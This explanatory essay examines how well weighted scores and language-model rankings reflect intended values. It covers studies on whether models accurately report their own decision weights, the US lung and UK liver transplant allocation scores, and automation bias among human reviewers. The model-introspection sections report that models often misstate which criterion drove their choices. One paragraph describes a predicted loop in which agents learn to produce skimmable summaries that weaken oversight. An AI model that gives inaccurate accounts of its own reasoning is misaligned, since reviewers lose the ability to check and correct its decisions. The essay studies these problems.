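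Even if people turned out to be as inconsistent as models, replacing many people with one model would change who bears the errors. Caseworkers have different quirks that partly cancel out across a city, whereas one model applies the same quirks to every family. Adding more models may not help as much as adding more people. In Han and Kim's study, three model judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 percent of the comparisons in which each judge picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent. Some of the excess must come from odd votes, since each comparison had only one voter and any sensible judge would disagree with a careless vote. With several voters per comparison, researchers could measure how much of the excess comes from mistakes the models share.

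## Whether a model's stated weights are the ones it uses

A reviewer can ask a model that ranked site A first how much weight it gave to reach and to building condition. The model will usually answer, but a plausible answer may have little to do with how it chose. Researchers test this by inferring the weights from many of the model's choices and comparing them with the weights it reports. The reported and inferred weights are usually related, but probably too loosely for the reported weights to settle a choice as close as the one between A and B.

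### Inferring weights from choices

One choice between A and B shows only which side of the 4/7 threshold a model is on. To estimate its weights, researchers make up many pairs of options, vary the criteria independently and record what the model picks. They then fit a logistic regression, which for clinic sites would be

P(first site) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the first site's advantages in reach and building condition, each as a fraction of that attribute's range. The software looks for the coefficients β₁ and β₂ that make the recorded choices most likely.

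Suppose the estimated coefficients are 6 for reach and 3 for building condition. The weights are then 2/3 and 1/3, so a building point is worth 10,000 residents. Site A is ahead of Site B by half the range of reach and behind by two thirds of the range of building condition. The sum is 6 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.67, or about 1, so the model picks A 73 percent of the time. With coefficients of 12 and 6, the weights would be the same, but the model would pick A 88 percent of the time. The size of the coefficients depends on how consistently a model chooses, so researchers compare models by ratios of coefficients or by changes in probability.

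If this model's explanation to a reviewer listed equal weights for the criteria, it would contradict the model's choice, because equal weights put B first.

### Models trained on assigned weights

A model might describe its weights correctly just by guessing. Most people prefer a quiet flat to a noisy one, so a model that described typical preferences could easily be right about its own. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving models random preferences.

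They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between flats or Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five criteria, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each criterion, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data held 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, and did not include the weights.

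Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers inferred the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider a decision for each character and report only how heavily it was weighting each criterion. They averaged ten reports per character. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
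|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred weights and reports from the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred weights and reports after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights, which rules out guessing. For the last row, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half the characters, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

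They also tested whether this training helped the models report preferences they already had. Each model made 100 choices for each of 100 characters whose decisions had not appeared in the training data. After the training, the correlation between reported and inferred weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

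These results are impressive, but the correlations may overstate how accurately the models reported the size of their weights. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to +100, a report that gave every weight the right sign but the same size would have a correlation of about 0.87. A correlation of 0.75 could therefore come mostly from getting the signs right. The authority already knows that more reach is better than less, and needs to know how much reach matters relative to building condition. On the other hand, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, so even a perfect report would not reach a correlation of 1.

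The test on existing preferences also does not protect against guessing. A model's idea of what most people want could shape both its choices and its reports, and training might only make it better at putting that idea into numbers.

The experiments also do not show that the models examine their own workings. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning the weights may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the controls against guessing but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. A stored description could become wrong if something in the conversation changed the weights.

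A model can also act on its weights well before it can report them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment with open models and followed them through training. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights inferred from its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their own weights.

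The difference seems to depend partly on where a network stores what it learns. When Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of their training from the 32B model layer by layer, the accurate reporter's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one's. They also found that a 14B model gave much more accurate reports when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers out of 40. Their explanation is that the parts of a network that produce reports can use the weights only if they are stored in early enough layers. A reviewer can't see from outside where the weights are stored, and a model that chooses well may still report its weights inaccurately.

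### Naming the criterion that decided a choice

Reviewers are more likely to ask a model for its main reason than for five numbers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the criterion that mattered most in each choice. They tested each model in thinking and non-thinking settings. Every option had a low, medium or high level on four criteria, and neither option in a pair dominated the other.

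For each model, setting and subject, the researchers fitted a regression to 4,800 choices and used it to predict choices on new problems. They also calculated each criterion's contribution to the predicted choice by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the options on that criterion. The criterion with the largest weight doesn't always contribute the most. Suppose a model gives reach 0.6 of the weight, and one site serves 10,000 more people than another and has a building rated 3 points higher. Reach contributes 0.1 to that site's lead, while building condition contributes 0.4 despite its smaller weight.

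The regression predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that weighted the criteria equally. But the criterion a model named matched the regression's main criterion only 61.0 percent of the time. The match rate ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano on software, without thinking, to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini on policy, with thinking. When Freedman and Toni included an irrelevant criterion, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it, so they weren't naming criteria at random.

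Some of the mismatches are near-ties. The stated and inferred criteria differed 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11 percent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

When the stated and inferred criteria differ, the regression could be wrong about which mattered more, so Freedman and Toni tested both by changing the options. If safety decided a choice, for example, giving both options medium safety should often change it. In the 314 cases where the criteria differed, equalising the inferred criterion changed the model's choice 59.6 percent of the time, and equalising the stated one changed it 30.6 percent of the time. Some of these changes were probably random, because across all the models, two answers to the same problem differed about 27 percent of the time when the researchers reordered the prompt or ran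 it again. But the gap between 59.6 and 30.6 percent is good evidence that the regression identified the more influential criterion more often than the model did.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The experiments by Plunkett and colleagues and by Freedman and Toni mostly measured different things, so they may disagree less than they seem to about how well models know their own weights. The strongest evidence that models aren't just guessing comes from assigned weights, whereas Freedman and Toni studied priorities that the models already had. For existing preferences, before any training to report weights, the correlation between stated and actual weights was only 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, which is consistent with partial knowledge.

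Naming the most important criterion can also be harder than reporting weights that correlate with the real ones. Suppose a model's real weights on four criteria are 55, 60, 20 and 10, and it reports 60, 55, 20 and 10. The correlation is 0.99, but the report puts the wrong criterion first. A model that could report only the signs of its weights would get no help from them in Freedman and Toni's experiment, because a higher level was always better.

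The third difference is that only Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report. They did not ask the models to name a deciding criterion, though, so neither experiment shows whether such training would reduce the mismatches. Until someone tests this, a reviewer should probably treat an ordinary chatbot's explanation as the report of an untrained model.

### Hotel rooms and the effect of user context

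Even an accurate report may apply only to the conversation in which the model gave it. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf in 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and six features. A regression on the choices gives the model's willingness to pay for each feature:

willingness to pay = −β(feature) / β(price)

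The minus sign is there because a higher price normally makes a room less attractive. If a harbour view adds 0.3 to the sum in the regression and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.001, the view is worth HK$300 a night. The table compares the values of three features with those that Masiero and colleagues estimated for people in a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
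|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |

These values changed drastically when the prompt described the user. For a student on a tight budget, GPT-4o's value for club access fell to HK$160, and Gemini always chose the cheaper room. For a business traveller whose company was paying, GPT-4o's value rose to HK$12,730 and Gemini's to HK$92,562. These last figures are so high because price had almost no effect on the choice, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. They aren't realistic bids, since no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

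An assistant should take account of who is paying, but some of the other shifts are harder to defend. Adding three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6 to 10. Removing a mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description cut the value Llama placed on club access from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A model influenced by such wording might accurately report a high weight for the club without mentioning the description that produced it.

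In a larger audit, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models choose among five hotels with randomly assigned features and give a reason. For each model, they ranked the features by how often its reasons mentioned them and by their inferred influence on its choices. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2 percent of the total influence across all the models. Position on the list accounted for 4.1 percent, and being listed first was worth about $12 a night, but at most 0.7 percent of reasons mentioned position. Asking a model to divide 100 points between reach and building condition would miss such an influence, because list position isn't among the possible answers.

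### Inferred weights are estimates too

The weights inferred from a model's choices are an imperfect standard for judging the weights it states. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair, GPT-4o's estimated value for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Estimates can be stable with more data. *JudgeProfile*, a 2026 paper on models that judge text, split each judge's verdicts in half and got nearly the same weights from both halves, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. But the paper also cautions that such weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

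The regression also assumes that the model adds up weighted differences. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible rules, one of which could treat each combination of differences separately. All three rules predicted about 80 percent of choices, and the main criterion each identified matched the one the model stated about 61 percent of the time. But the simplest and most flexible rules identified different main criteria in about 7 percent of cases, so a small part of the apparent error in the models' reports depends on the researchers' choice of formula.

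Context can also change choices in ways that a shift in weights doesn't explain well. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), models chose between standard and premium products. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a routine purchase. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both lower sensitivity to price and higher sensitivity to quality, the shift that would naturally explain this result.

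The assumption matters most if a model follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Suppose it rejects any site whose building scores below 5 for condition and ranks the rest by reach. A regression would still assign a weight to building condition and might predict most of the choices, as a weighted sum did for the decision makers that Cousins and colleagues simulated. If the model then reported that building condition had no weight above the minimum, its report would be correct but disagree with the regression. The authority could check the report by raising one site's building score from 4 to 5 and then from 5 to 6, while keeping everything else fixed. Under the reported rule, only the first change could affect the model's choice.

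## Scores that rank transplant patients in the United States and Britain

The scores that rank lung patients in the United States and liver patients in Britain come from explicit formulas, not language models, so their weights don't have to be inferred. Statistical models fitted to the records of earlier patients predict how long someone will live with and without a transplant. Fixed arithmetic then turns those predictions, and for lungs several other facts, into a score. Both scores have been used to rank real patients for years, so the results can be compared with what the designers intended.

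### How the lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which American patients receive offers of donated organs. Before March 2023, its rules for lungs from adult donors came close to lexical priority. Patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first, then those in the next ring out, and so on through six rings. Age and blood type divided the rings into 36 classes, and medical need mattered only within a class, so a desperately ill patient 251 miles away ranked below a much healthier one 249 miles away.

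The replacement, a weighted sum called the Composite Allocation Score (CAS), took effect on 9 March 2023. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for OPTN's board, divides the score's 100 points among five goals.

| Goal | Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Outcome | Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
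| Biological disadvantage | Blood type | 5 |
| | Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 |
| | Height | 5 |
| Patient access | Under 18 | 20 |
| | Past living organ donor | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | Travel | 5 |
| | Proximity | 5 |

Each attribute has a scale from 0 to 100. Urgency has a weight of 25 percent, so a patient who rates 75.608 for urgency gets 18.902 points. OPTN fixed the scales in advance, so adding a patient to the list cannot reverse the order of two others, which is what adding site D did in the clinic example.

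The scales contain value judgments too. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, because OPTN's lung committee counted every extra day of life equally. Points for urgency rise more steeply as death approaches. The committee reasoned that if a day passes, someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their access to a transplant, while someone who can wait 100 days loses only 1 percent.

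### From stated priorities to weights

OPTN ran an AHP exercise, which ended in October 2020, to find out what people wanted the score to favour. The 196 volunteers, who included patients, relatives and clinicians, compared the attributes in pairs. They gave high priority to children, survival after a transplant, survival on the waiting list and patients who are hard to match. Efficiency ranked low, except among people from organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and find recipients for them. OPTN had recruited mainly through the transplant community, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

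The old lung allocation rules implied very different priorities. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) fitted a regression to 6,466 ranked lists from 2018, much as researchers infer from a language model's choices how much weight it gives each factor. Distance accounted for 81 percent of the score, medical priority for 10 percent, blood type for 5 percent and age for 4 percent.

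The 81 percent figure depends on the range of distances, however, because the calculation multiplies each coefficient by the gap between the best and worst values. The farthest patient was 4,415 nautical miles from the donor. If the calculation covered only the first 1,000 miles, distance would account for about 48 percent. In the same regression, being 143 miles closer counted the same as 25 extra points on the old 100-point medical priority scale, and that trade-off doesn't depend on the range.

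The committee then used simulations to compare different weights. It gave the two survival attributes a combined 40, 45 or 50 percent of the total, in line with the AHP responses, and either weighted them equally or gave urgency twice the weight of the other. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) reports the simulated deaths over two years.

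| Rules | Efficiency weight | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | 435 | 195 |
| Equal survival weights | 10% | 260 | 353 |
| Equal survival weights | 15% | 269 | 283 |
| Equal survival weights | 20% | 280 | 236 |
| Urgency counts double | 10% | 231 | 345 |
| Urgency counts double | 15% | 236 | 288 |
| Urgency counts double | 20% | 247 | 245 |

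The committee made a deliberate value choice when it adopted equal survival weights and 10 percent for efficiency. In the simulation, counting urgency double led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but it raised the share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant from 23.4 to 23.7 percent, or by roughly 14 people among about 5,100 transplants. The rejected version therefore saved more lives over two years. The case for equal weights rests on longer survival, which the simulation did not follow, and on the AHP responses, which favoured them.

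The AHP responses therefore limited the committee's options without settling every weight. The briefing is also unclear about how closely the final score follows those responses. The final score gave biological disadvantage a weight of 15 percent. The briefing describes simulations that gave it 17 percent as among the closest to the respondents' weights, but elsewhere it puts their weight for biology at about 40 percent.

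The committee also chose the five-year horizon. The first simulations covered one year after the transplant, as the old score had. Some people in the AHP exercise objected that one year was too short, and an analysis found five-year predictions about as reliable, so the committee switched. In simulations after the switch, patients aged 65 or over received 30 to 33 percent of transplants, down from 36 percent, although waiting list deaths fell in every age group.

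Two transplant directors in Tampa commented on the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. They argued that older people with scarred lungs benefit greatly from a transplant but lose points because long-term survival counts for so much. Better predictions would not resolve their objection, which is to how many years of survival the score considers and how much weight it gives them.

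Results since the score took effect support its defenders. RT Magazine reported a study in which 11.2 percent of patients died or left the list without a transplant before 2017, when OPTN first widened the area for sharing lungs. The figure was 8.4 percent after that change and 4.1 percent under the CAS. According to the American Thoracic Society's *Waitlist Deaths Dropped Under New Lung Transplant Allocation System* (2025), the sickest patients gained most. Medical care and donor supply may also have changed between these periods, but a fall this large, in the direction the simulations predicted, is good evidence that the score met its main goal.

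### Why patients with blood type O lost access

Patients with blood type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit patients of every blood type. The old rules protected type O patients by offering lungs to people with the donor's own blood type first. The CAS dropped that priority and gave hard-to-match patients points instead. If x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out, the original formula was

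points = 5 × (100ˣ − 1) / 99

For type O, x is about 0.5, which gives 0.455 points out of a possible 5. The curve climbs steeply only near x = 1, and no blood type gets there. By contrast, a patient with antibodies against almost every donor could earn nearly all 5 points for that attribute. Because blood type scores covered so little of the 5-point range, blood type's real influence on the ranking was less than a tenth of its stated weight.

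The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because simulations predicted that the transplant rate for type O patients would rise anyway, from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. But *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the simulations mistakenly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type.

In the first three months of the CAS, transplants fell from 308 to 276 for type O patients and rose for patients of every other blood type. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients dropped from 86.3 to 67.5 percent. The rating scale and the loss of the old priority caused the harm, which did not show up in a faulty prediction and became apparent only once patients were waiting longer.

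On 27 September 2023, OPTN changed the scale but kept the weight at 5. It divided each x by the figure for type O, which put type O at the top of the scale, and replaced the curve with a gentler one, (25ˣ − 1) / 24.

| Blood type | Share of donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
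| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared the periods before and after this change. After adjustment for differences between patients, the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 percent. It went from 40 percent to 52 percent of the rate type A patients had before the change, but was still the lowest of any blood type.

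OPTN said nobody could accurately predict how many people the original scale harmed, according to ArcaMax's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients*. Lyden and colleagues estimated the effect for the six and a half months before the change. With the revised points, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had about 5 fewer deaths, while type A patients would have had about 4 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, so the mistake seems to have mainly changed which patients died.

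Whether type O patients are worse off than under the old rules depends on whether they are compared with their own past or with other patients. OPTN (2025), in its summary of a meeting on 14 October 2025, compared the two years after the revision with the two years before the CAS. Type O patients got transplants faster in the later period and died less often on the list. But patients with other blood types gained more, so the gap in transplant rates widened. Someone who cares most about each group's chance of survival could call this a success, while someone who cares most about equal access could call it a failure.

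Type O patients already get all 5 points, so changing the rating scale can do little more to close the gap. The remaining dispute is about how much weight to give blood type. In simulations, a higher weight narrowed the gap while total deaths and travel distances stayed about the same. Some committee members still wanted urgent patients with other blood types to be able to receive type O lungs, which limits how high the weight can be set.

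### Lungs offered out of score order

Organ procurement organisations are supposed to offer lungs to patients in score order, but they sometimes skip patients. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration announced that its preliminary analysis had found a rise in offers that skipped patients, and that the rise "correlates with" the introduction of the Composite Allocation Score.

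Some evidence beyond timing suggests that the new score contributed to the increase in skipping. The score mixes near and distant patients, so the first 25 places on a typical list now involve about 15 hospitals, up from about 8. OPTN (2025) noted in its summary of a meeting on 30 October that skipping was more common on lists with more hospitals near the top. HRSA officials also said that skipping had increased most in areas where travel distances and logistical problems had grown.

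Other facts fit the explanation less well. Most skipping happens early in the list, before an organisation has had to contact many hospitals. A few organisations account for most of the cases, although every organisation uses the same score. One organisation's representative said it had placed only five lungs out of order that year, four of them because the donor's family or hospital had set a time limit. Skipping has also increased for organs other than lungs. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports skipping in 19 percent of all transplants from deceased donors in 2024, six times the rate of a few years earlier. HRSA admitted that its information on the reasons for skipping was poor.

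More lungs went to patients out of order after the score changed, but this doesn't prove that the score was the cause. Even if it was, a ranking can express people's values well and still be difficult to carry out. Skipping patients still matters for those values. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) associates it with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. In OPTN's data, 87 percent of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients when organisations followed the list and 78 percent when they didn't. Skipping patients may sometimes save a lung that would otherwise be wasted, as when a surgeon turns it down in the operating room.

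The lung committee recommended stricter monitoring and faster offers, and opposed any change to the score that would probably increase deaths on the waiting list. Preliminary simulations suggested that giving efficiency more weight would increase those deaths and widen the gap for patients with blood type O. An HRSA official replied that such models may not reflect reality when organisations don't follow the rules.

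On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board used its emergency powers to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent. It cut every other weight in proportion, so urgency fell from 25 to 23.6 points and blood type from 5 to 4.7. The other attributes now all count for less against distance. The full range of efficiency was worth 40 percent of the full range of urgency and is now worth 64 percent. The board also replaced the two distance scales with a single one, so the value of any particular mile did not change in line with the weight. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the aims as shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance.

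In a letter with other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) called skipping "a problem that has largely resolved itself" and warned that the change would cost lives. The foundation also reported that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation said OPTN had not shown the remedy would work. HRSA itself expects the change to reduce skipping but not end it.

A study by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University re-ranked patients under the new weights. RT Magazine reported that 23.9 percent of patients in the top ten fell out of it, and that patients with features such as blood type O lost the most priority. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports that patients far from regions with many donors may also lose access. Patients who leave the top ten may still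 get a transplant, since hospitals turn down many offers and about a quarter of lungs go to someone below 25th place. But the earlier simulations, which were faulty on blood type, also predicted more deaths at 15 percent than at 10. The board made a value choice to accept a probable increase in deaths in return for shorter journeys and an uncertain gain in compliance.

### The British liver score

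Britain's Transplant Benefit Score, which came into use in March 2018, has no separate points for urgency, age or distance. It is the difference between two predictions:

benefit = expected days alive with a transplant − expected days alive without one

Both predictions cover the next five years. The score ranks most adults on the waiting list when a liver becomes available from a brain-dead donor. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the patients. Before 2018, centres chose the patients for both kinds of liver.

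The official evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, supports the scheme. In simulations, combining the two predictions did better than ranking by either one alone. In the scheme's first two years of use, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after joining the list improved, while survival after transplant did not fall.

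Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, groups patients by the year they joined the list. In the yearly groups since the scheme began, between 6 and 12 percent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10 to 11 percent in the groups before it. This range suggests that the early improvement has not held in every year, and at least one group did slightly worse than patients under the old system, though the pandemic disrupted the scheme and closed several centres for a time. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

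NHS Blood and Transplant also updated the score's predictive models in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although being in hospital was a statistically significant predictor in patients without cancer. A committee made that decision after discussion, so even the predictive part of the score contains some human judgment.

### The dispute over age

The strongest criticism of the liver score is that it favours older patients. In 2024, researchers used hospital and synthetic data to calculate scores for 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed over two decades. The older and younger groups were equally ill by UKELD, the British measure of liver disease severity.

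| Median | Ages 25 to 49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list (a UKELD below 49). Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank liver patients by severity, did not favor older patients in this way.

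The survival predictions may be partly wrong. The researchers warn of short follow-up and biases in waiting list data. Prediction is probably also difficult because the sickest patients often receive transplants, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. If the models exaggerate the effect of age on survival without a transplant, younger patients miss out on livers because of a statistical error.

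But even if the predictions were correct, people could still dispute the time horizon. Suppose that a 65-year-old would live 10 years after a transplant and a 35-year-old would live 30. The score counts only the first 5 years for each. If they would live 0.7 and 2.4 years without a transplant, as the medians in the table suggest, the older patient gains 4.3 years and the younger one 2.6, so the older patient ranks first. Over a lifetime, the gains would be 9.3 and 27.6 years, and the younger patient would rank first.

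Defenders can answer that the scheme achieved its aim. It moved livers towards people who would otherwise soon die, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. NHS Blood and Transplant's review is consistent with a shift in who benefits, since the ages of people joining the list stayed much the same while recipients' ages changed. But the review doesn't show that the score caused the whole shift, because the age mix also changed for livers that the score doesn't allocate.

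A five-year horizon doesn't favour older people by itself. The American lung score also uses a five-year horizon, but in simulations it moved lungs away from patients over 65. It awards separate points for longer survival after the transplant, whereas the liver score subtracts the time a patient would have lived without one. Counting life-years gained and stopping the count at five years are both value choices. A longer horizon would probably send more livers to younger patients and lead to more deaths among older patients on the waiting list. It would also require predictions decades beyond most of the available follow-up.

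## What human reviewers do with a score

Patients, surgeons and federal officials have argued over the American lung score for years, using transplant records as evidence. Most rankings get far less scrutiny. A reviewer looks at one list once and accepts, changes or rejects it. This review catches some errors reasonably well, and organisations tend to treat it as the safeguard against a bad score, but a list can reflect the wrong values without looking wrong. Experiments on reviewers mostly test errors of fact, and people often miss even those when nothing on the page reveals them.

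### Why a faulty weighting is hard to see

Suppose a reviewer at the health authority sees site B ranked first with 0.75 and site A second with 0.67. The list doesn't show that A would lead if someone had nominated the derelict site D, if reach had 60 percent of the weight, or if the software had divided each figure by the best one instead of using min-max scaling. The size of B's lead doesn't show this either, because A leads by the same 0.08 when D is included. A reviewer who saw either list alone would have the same reason to trust it.

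This is true when reviewers see only the ranked list. A reviewer who also had the raw figures, the weights and half an hour with a spreadsheet could find all three reversals, so they go unnoticed only if the working is hidden or nobody has time to check it. Errors are harder to find when a language model ranks the sites directly, because it may have no working to show and may misreport its weights. Some errors also persist after the formula is published, as the lung score's treatment of blood type did.

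If the reviewer thinks A should come first, the totals can't show whether a fact, a weight or the method is wrong. They also can't show whether the score matches the authority's values and the reviewer simply cares more about reach than the authority does, in which case the list should stand. Similarly, lungs offered out of score order could indicate either poor compliance or a score that gives too little weight to distance.

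Reviewers can assess a score better if they ask for the exchange rate behind it. If they learn that one building point counts as much as 20,000 residents, they can decide whether that seems too much. This helps separate factual errors from disagreements about values, but it doesn't establish whose values should prevail, since the authority may have chosen 20,000 deliberately.

Agreement is also hard to interpret. B should rank first for anyone who values a building point at more than 15,000 residents, so approval doesn't show whether a reviewer values it at 16,000 or 200,000. A reviewer who had never thought about the rate might approve the list too.

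As approvals accumulate, someone may cite them as evidence that the score works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could become a feedback loop in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person for permission along the way. Tired overseers approve quickly, and developers count the approvals as successes. Training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This is a prediction from a position paper, and nobody has measured the whole loop. A fixed formula for ranking clinic sites doesn't learn from approvals, but an authority might still cite a year of accepted rankings as a reason to keep the formula's weights.

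An approval is weak evidence that a score is faithful if reviewers often approve bad rankings too. Suppose they approve 95 percent of rankings from a faithful score and 80 percent from an unfaithful one, and the authority initially gives its score a 50 percent chance of being faithful. One approval raises that probability to only 54 percent. Ten approvals would raise it to about 85 percent if each were independent evidence, but they aren't independent when the same reviewer judges ten rankings produced with the same weights. A single rejection lowers the probability from 50 to 20 percent. A rejection is therefore much stronger evidence than an approval, but it is also easier for an organisation to dismiss as one person's opinion.

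### Errors that reviewers catch and miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an experiment involving 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment's full results are more mixed than this summary.

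Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure for a particular year and type of emissions, "according to the AI", and people marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Everyone saw the same ten tables. For the first three, the figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. The results came from the remaining seven, where four figures were wrong.

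Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion incorrect. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

That balance might not hold for a ranking. Accepting a list of clinic sites takes only a signature, but rejecting it usually means proposing another list and defending it to colleagues, which is far more work than typing in a number. Money may not offset this. In the experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Starting with three wrong suggestions had no consistent effect either, although it might be expected to make people more careful.

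Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of missed errors. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI at least a week before the task, those with more favourable views missed more errors. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

The kind of error mattered most of all.

| What the AI suggested | Participants who responded correctly |
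|---|---|
| A figure with wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |
| A correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unsure of the rules | 21% |

People did well when they could find the error by comparing the suggestion with the table. When they had to apply a definition, they did worse than chance because they didn't understand the rule well enough to judge, even though every screen listed the main rules. Excessive trust can't be the whole explanation, since nearly four in five people overrode a correct suggestion in the last row.

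A wrong building score is like the errors in the first two rows, because a reviewer can check it against the surveyor's report. An unwanted exchange rate is more like the error in the third row, but the authority's preferred rate may not appear on the screen or anywhere else. The comparison is loose, and each percentage comes from very few tables, but the gap between 82 and 31 percent is large.

### Recommendations and standards of evidence

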